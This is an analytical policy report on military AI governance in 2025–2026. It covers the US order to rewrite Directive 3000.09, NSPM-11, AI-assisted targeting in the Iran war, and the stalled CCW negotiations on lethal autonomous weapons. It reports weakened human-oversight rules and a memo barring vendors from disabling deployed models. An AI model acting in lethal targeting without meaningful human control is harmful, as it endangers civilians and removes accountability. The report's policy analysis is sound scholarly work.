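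Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. If it holds, it goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, and it includes China, the one major AI power that has not endorsed the Declaration. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to writing the software's instructions a month earlier, and neither side can hold the other to a particular meaning without a written text.

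### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

At home, the administration set out to speed up the military's adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force and told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic when it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

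On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). This ban does not necessarily conflict with the Declaration's safeguards measure (J), which concerns the armed forces' own ability to switch a system off.

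After the first update, the Pentagon must review the Directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Directive has never had a fixed review schedule before. Just over ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 revision, so annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology. They would also give each administration frequent chances to loosen the rules.

The update was due on 3 September. It was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the update's effect on the senior reviews is unknown. Outside experts have meanwhile proposed changes. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This change might extend the senior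 review to some targeting software that it now leaves out.

The review matters to the Declaration because it is the standard American example of senior oversight under measure C. If the new version weakened the review, the United States would not clearly be in breach, since oversight under the measure need only be effective and appropriate, but other governments would lose their worked example.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that such a fast rewrite left little time for analysis. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that a host country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. He asked for answers by 26 June, but had not heard back when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For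 Debate* about a week after his letter.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That misdescribes the 2023 text, which does not require a person to approve each engagement. The official may have meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

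Some senators would rather put the safeguards into law. Their version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make some of the Directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The phrase about human judgment was removed from the Declaration in November 2023, and the bill does not define it either.

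Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, is less worried about the rewrite than Gallego is. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to care about reliability because they don't want weapons that fail. He still thinks Congress should legislate to keep people at the centre of decisions to use force. His argument is reasonable for failures that endanger a commander's own troops or waste a missile, but weaker for mistakes that harm foreign civilians, because the commander may never learn of them.

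The war with Iran in 2026 shows how serious such mistakes can be. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, though planners may have examined many of the targets beforehand. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is not established whether AI contributed to that error. Several of the Declaration's measures apply to a case like this, including those on data sources, testing and training, but the United States never promised to publish the information that would show whether its forces had followed them.

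Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and two months later an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

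## The dispute over a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need new international law. Most of the debate takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty to which states can add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. It has five protocols so far. Many of the Declaration's critics want a sixth protocol, or a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and judge the Declaration largely by whether it makes either more likely.

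### The Geneva talks

A group of governmental experts has led the CCW's work on lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2017. Both the group and the convention decide by consensus. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block an agreement, so a deal is likely to reflect what the least willing parties will accept, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes.

The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Delegates spent their ten days of meetings in 2025 reading through a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept updating (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

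The draft's supporters increasingly favour a two-tier approach. States would ban LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and regulate all the others. A drone that attacks every person it detects and cannot tell soldiers from civilians would presumably be banned. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal, perhaps with limits on where and for how long the crew could leave it in automatic mode. States still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in which tier.

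States also disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a definition that didn't require all three might include ordinary guided missiles. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see these disputes as a proxy for a bigger one about how many existing and planned weapons a future instrument would affect.

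The Declaration covers every military use of AI, while the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) cover only lethal autonomous weapons systems. A CCW protocol would legally bind the states that joined it, which the Declaration does not do. The CCW also has more than twice as many participants as the Declaration, including China, India, Israel and Russia, none of which was listed as endorsing the Declaration at its launch.

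The Declaration's "without prejudice" wording means that endorsing it does not count for or against any position in the CCW talks. Endorsement is therefore compatible with both Austria's demand for a treaty and U.S. opposition to one, and it does not commit a state to help treaty supporters.

### What the critics find missing

Jessica Dorsey, an international law scholar at Utrecht University, told Reuters at the launch in The Hague that the American text was a missed opportunity, and asked where its enforcement mechanism was. The Arms Control Association was less critical, titling its 2023 analysis "Constructive but Inadequate".

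Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, demand a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Declaration's most obvious gap, compared with the treaty they want, is that it prohibits nothing. An endorsing state could develop any autonomous weapon, provided it followed the recommended practices.

Several governments in the GGE reply that a ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully would add little, because humanitarian law already forbids them. They want more work on how existing law applies instead of new rules. The first tier, as worded, does largely repeat the law. But at present each government decides for itself whether its own weapons are lawful. A treaty could prohibit particular types of weapon or use, and a state could then no longer approve them through its own legal review. The Declaration leaves the decision about what is lawful entirely to each state.

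The Declaration also does not require human control over weapons. Some states in the GGE hold that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners have long used. It implies that a person keeps making real decisions while the weapon operates. Other states reply that the human role should depend on the circumstances. A crew under missile attack has seconds to react, and nobody near the incoming missile needs protecting, so more automation may be reasonable in that case than in a city.

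By 2025 the two sides had moved closer on human control. Most states in the GGE had accepted the chair's compromise term, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most agreed that the amount of control needed varies with the situation. They still disagreed about whether humanitarian law requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that it already does so implicitly. The United States called control and judgment useful guidance for obeying the law, but not legal requirements in themselves. The Declaration fits the American view but in one respect falls short of it, because the November 2023 revision removed even the recommendation of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

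Dorsey's question about enforcement is harder to answer, because the Declaration has no inspections, no reporting format and no body to hear complaints. Its defenders can fairly respond that a treaty might not have much more. The CCW has no general system of verification, and autonomy would be unusually hard to inspect. A software update could allow a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval to attack without it, and an inspector looking at the airframe would see no difference. Still, if a violation of a treaty came to light, other parties could say that the state had broken the law.

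Breadth is the Declaration's strongest point when it is compared with a treaty. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The Declaration applies to such a system, though it only makes recommendations, while a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) probably would not.

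A treaty would also not provide training in how to test software. In their 2025 submissions to the UN, states listed capacity-building and the sharing of good practice among their priorities for future talks on military AI. The Declaration's working groups were meant to offer this kind of help, and a military with few specialists might benefit more from it than from a ban on weapons it could not build.

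### The charge of diversion

Campaigners also worry that voluntary guidelines draw diplomatic effort away from a treaty and give reluctant governments an alternative to cite when they refuse one. This worry is reasonable, since the Declaration grew out of US resistance to a treaty.

Austria's record is evidence against the charge. It led the Declaration's working group on oversight, and it also sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Nor was it alone in doing both. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 CCW parties that were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument, and the signatories that Bruun and colleagues list include the Dominican Republic, France, Germany, Ireland and Portugal, which had all endorsed the Declaration. (The statement did not say whether the instrument should be binding, so it shows support for negotiations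 and not necessarily for a treaty.)

These cases show that endorsing the Declaration did not stop governments from pushing for more. They are weaker evidence about its effect on the United States, whose opposition mattered most to the campaigners. The United States had opposed a treaty before the Declaration existed and still opposed one in 2026, by which time it appeared to have lost interest in its own initiative. Without the Declaration, it might have felt more pressure to offer something in the GGE. But Russia, which had no part in the Declaration, resisted a treaty at least as hard, and under a consensus rule its objection alone would have been enough to block one.

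### Fragmentation and the Chinese objection

In June 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on military AI, based on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. It describes the Declaration and the REAIM summits and records the view that such initiatives are useful but risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts at the UN. Guterres himself recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

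The concern is partly about who gets a say and partly practical, since a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to every meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) argues for the General Assembly, where any UN member can contribute. Campaign groups can also take part in its consultations on autonomous weapons, but they had no such access to the Declaration's plenary in Maryland.

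The United States defends closed meetings on the grounds that they allow more candour, which is plausible for a discussion of failed software tests. Smaller groups can also move faster. The Declaration went from a first draft to 46 endorsing states in nine months, while the GGE has yet to produce any instrument. The Declaration moved quickly partly because it required so little of the states that joined.

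Events since 2023 suggest that work outside the UN can contribute to work inside it. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, also sponsored the 2024 General Assembly resolution that asked Guterres for his report. This is a good defense of REAIM against the charge of fragmentation, but a weaker defense of the Declaration, because the United States later came to oppose the same UN process.

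China objects more broadly to rival forums. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, issued two weeks before Vice President Harris announced the first states to endorse the Declaration, favours governance through the UN and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of AI. The initiative does not mention the Declaration, which fits that description only in part. The United States and its allies settled the wording among themselves, but Washington invited every state to join, and the guidelines do not restrict other countries' AI.

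China's own actions also weaken the argument, because its reluctance seems to be about more than the choice of forum. It did not support the outcome documents of the second and third REAIM summits, which more governments had helped to write, and it abstained when the General Assembly voted on LAWS in December 2025.

### The UN votes and the Geneva exchange

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. On 1 December 2025 it adopted two resolutions related to this dispute, and the United States voted against both.

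| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

In the first, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had voted for the previous year's resolution on the subject. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain the reversal, along with international tensions and objections to the wording.

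The American vote on the second resolution is more surprising because the resolution called for so little. Its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced the draft in committee said that the sponsors did not presume any fixed endpoint. The resolution did not commit anyone to a treaty, and it covered military AI broadly, as the United States had chosen to do in the Declaration.

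The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. According to Klare, much of the discussion concerned targeting systems and tools that recommend actions to commanders. Many participants feared that such tools speed up decisions so much that people have too little time to think, making escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants largely agreed to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly might do next.

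The Declaration's defenders had said these subjects needed a broader approach. An American delegation could have presented the ten measures there to governments that had never endorsed them. Endorsing states had promised to promote the measures internationally. That did not oblige the United States to attend any particular meeting, but its absence is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

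### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE finished its three-year mandate in early September 2026 by agreeing on a text. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it "an important step" (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the same text heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

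Support outside the consensus process remained high. In October, 163 states backed a new General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the GGE's future was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva the following month. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged delegates in a video message to pursue a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

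Seven countries, including Austria and Ireland, which have endorsed the Declaration, proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, with negotiations to finish by 2028. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Delegates then weakened the proposal step by step in closed meetings, as Løvold describes.

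| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
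| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold holds the United States jointly responsible for gradually weakening the text, and the activists quoted by ABC News also blamed both countries. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since no one has attributed a particular last-minute objection to the American delegation.

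States therefore have until 2028 to work out an instrument, but they have not settled its legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the outcome could also be viewed less favourably. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Under the old mandate, states were to work out only the elements of an instrument, so the new one is some progress. But Russia, the United States or any other party can still veto the result, so two more years of talks could easily end without an agreed instrument.

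Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, either through the General Assembly or outside the UN altogether, as other governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. At consultations in New York in May 2025, attended by 96 states, most still preferred the CCW for the time being, but they may now reconsider. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those bans. If all three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would constrain its members and might put some political pressure on non-members, but it would not bind the states with the greatest capacity to build such weapons.
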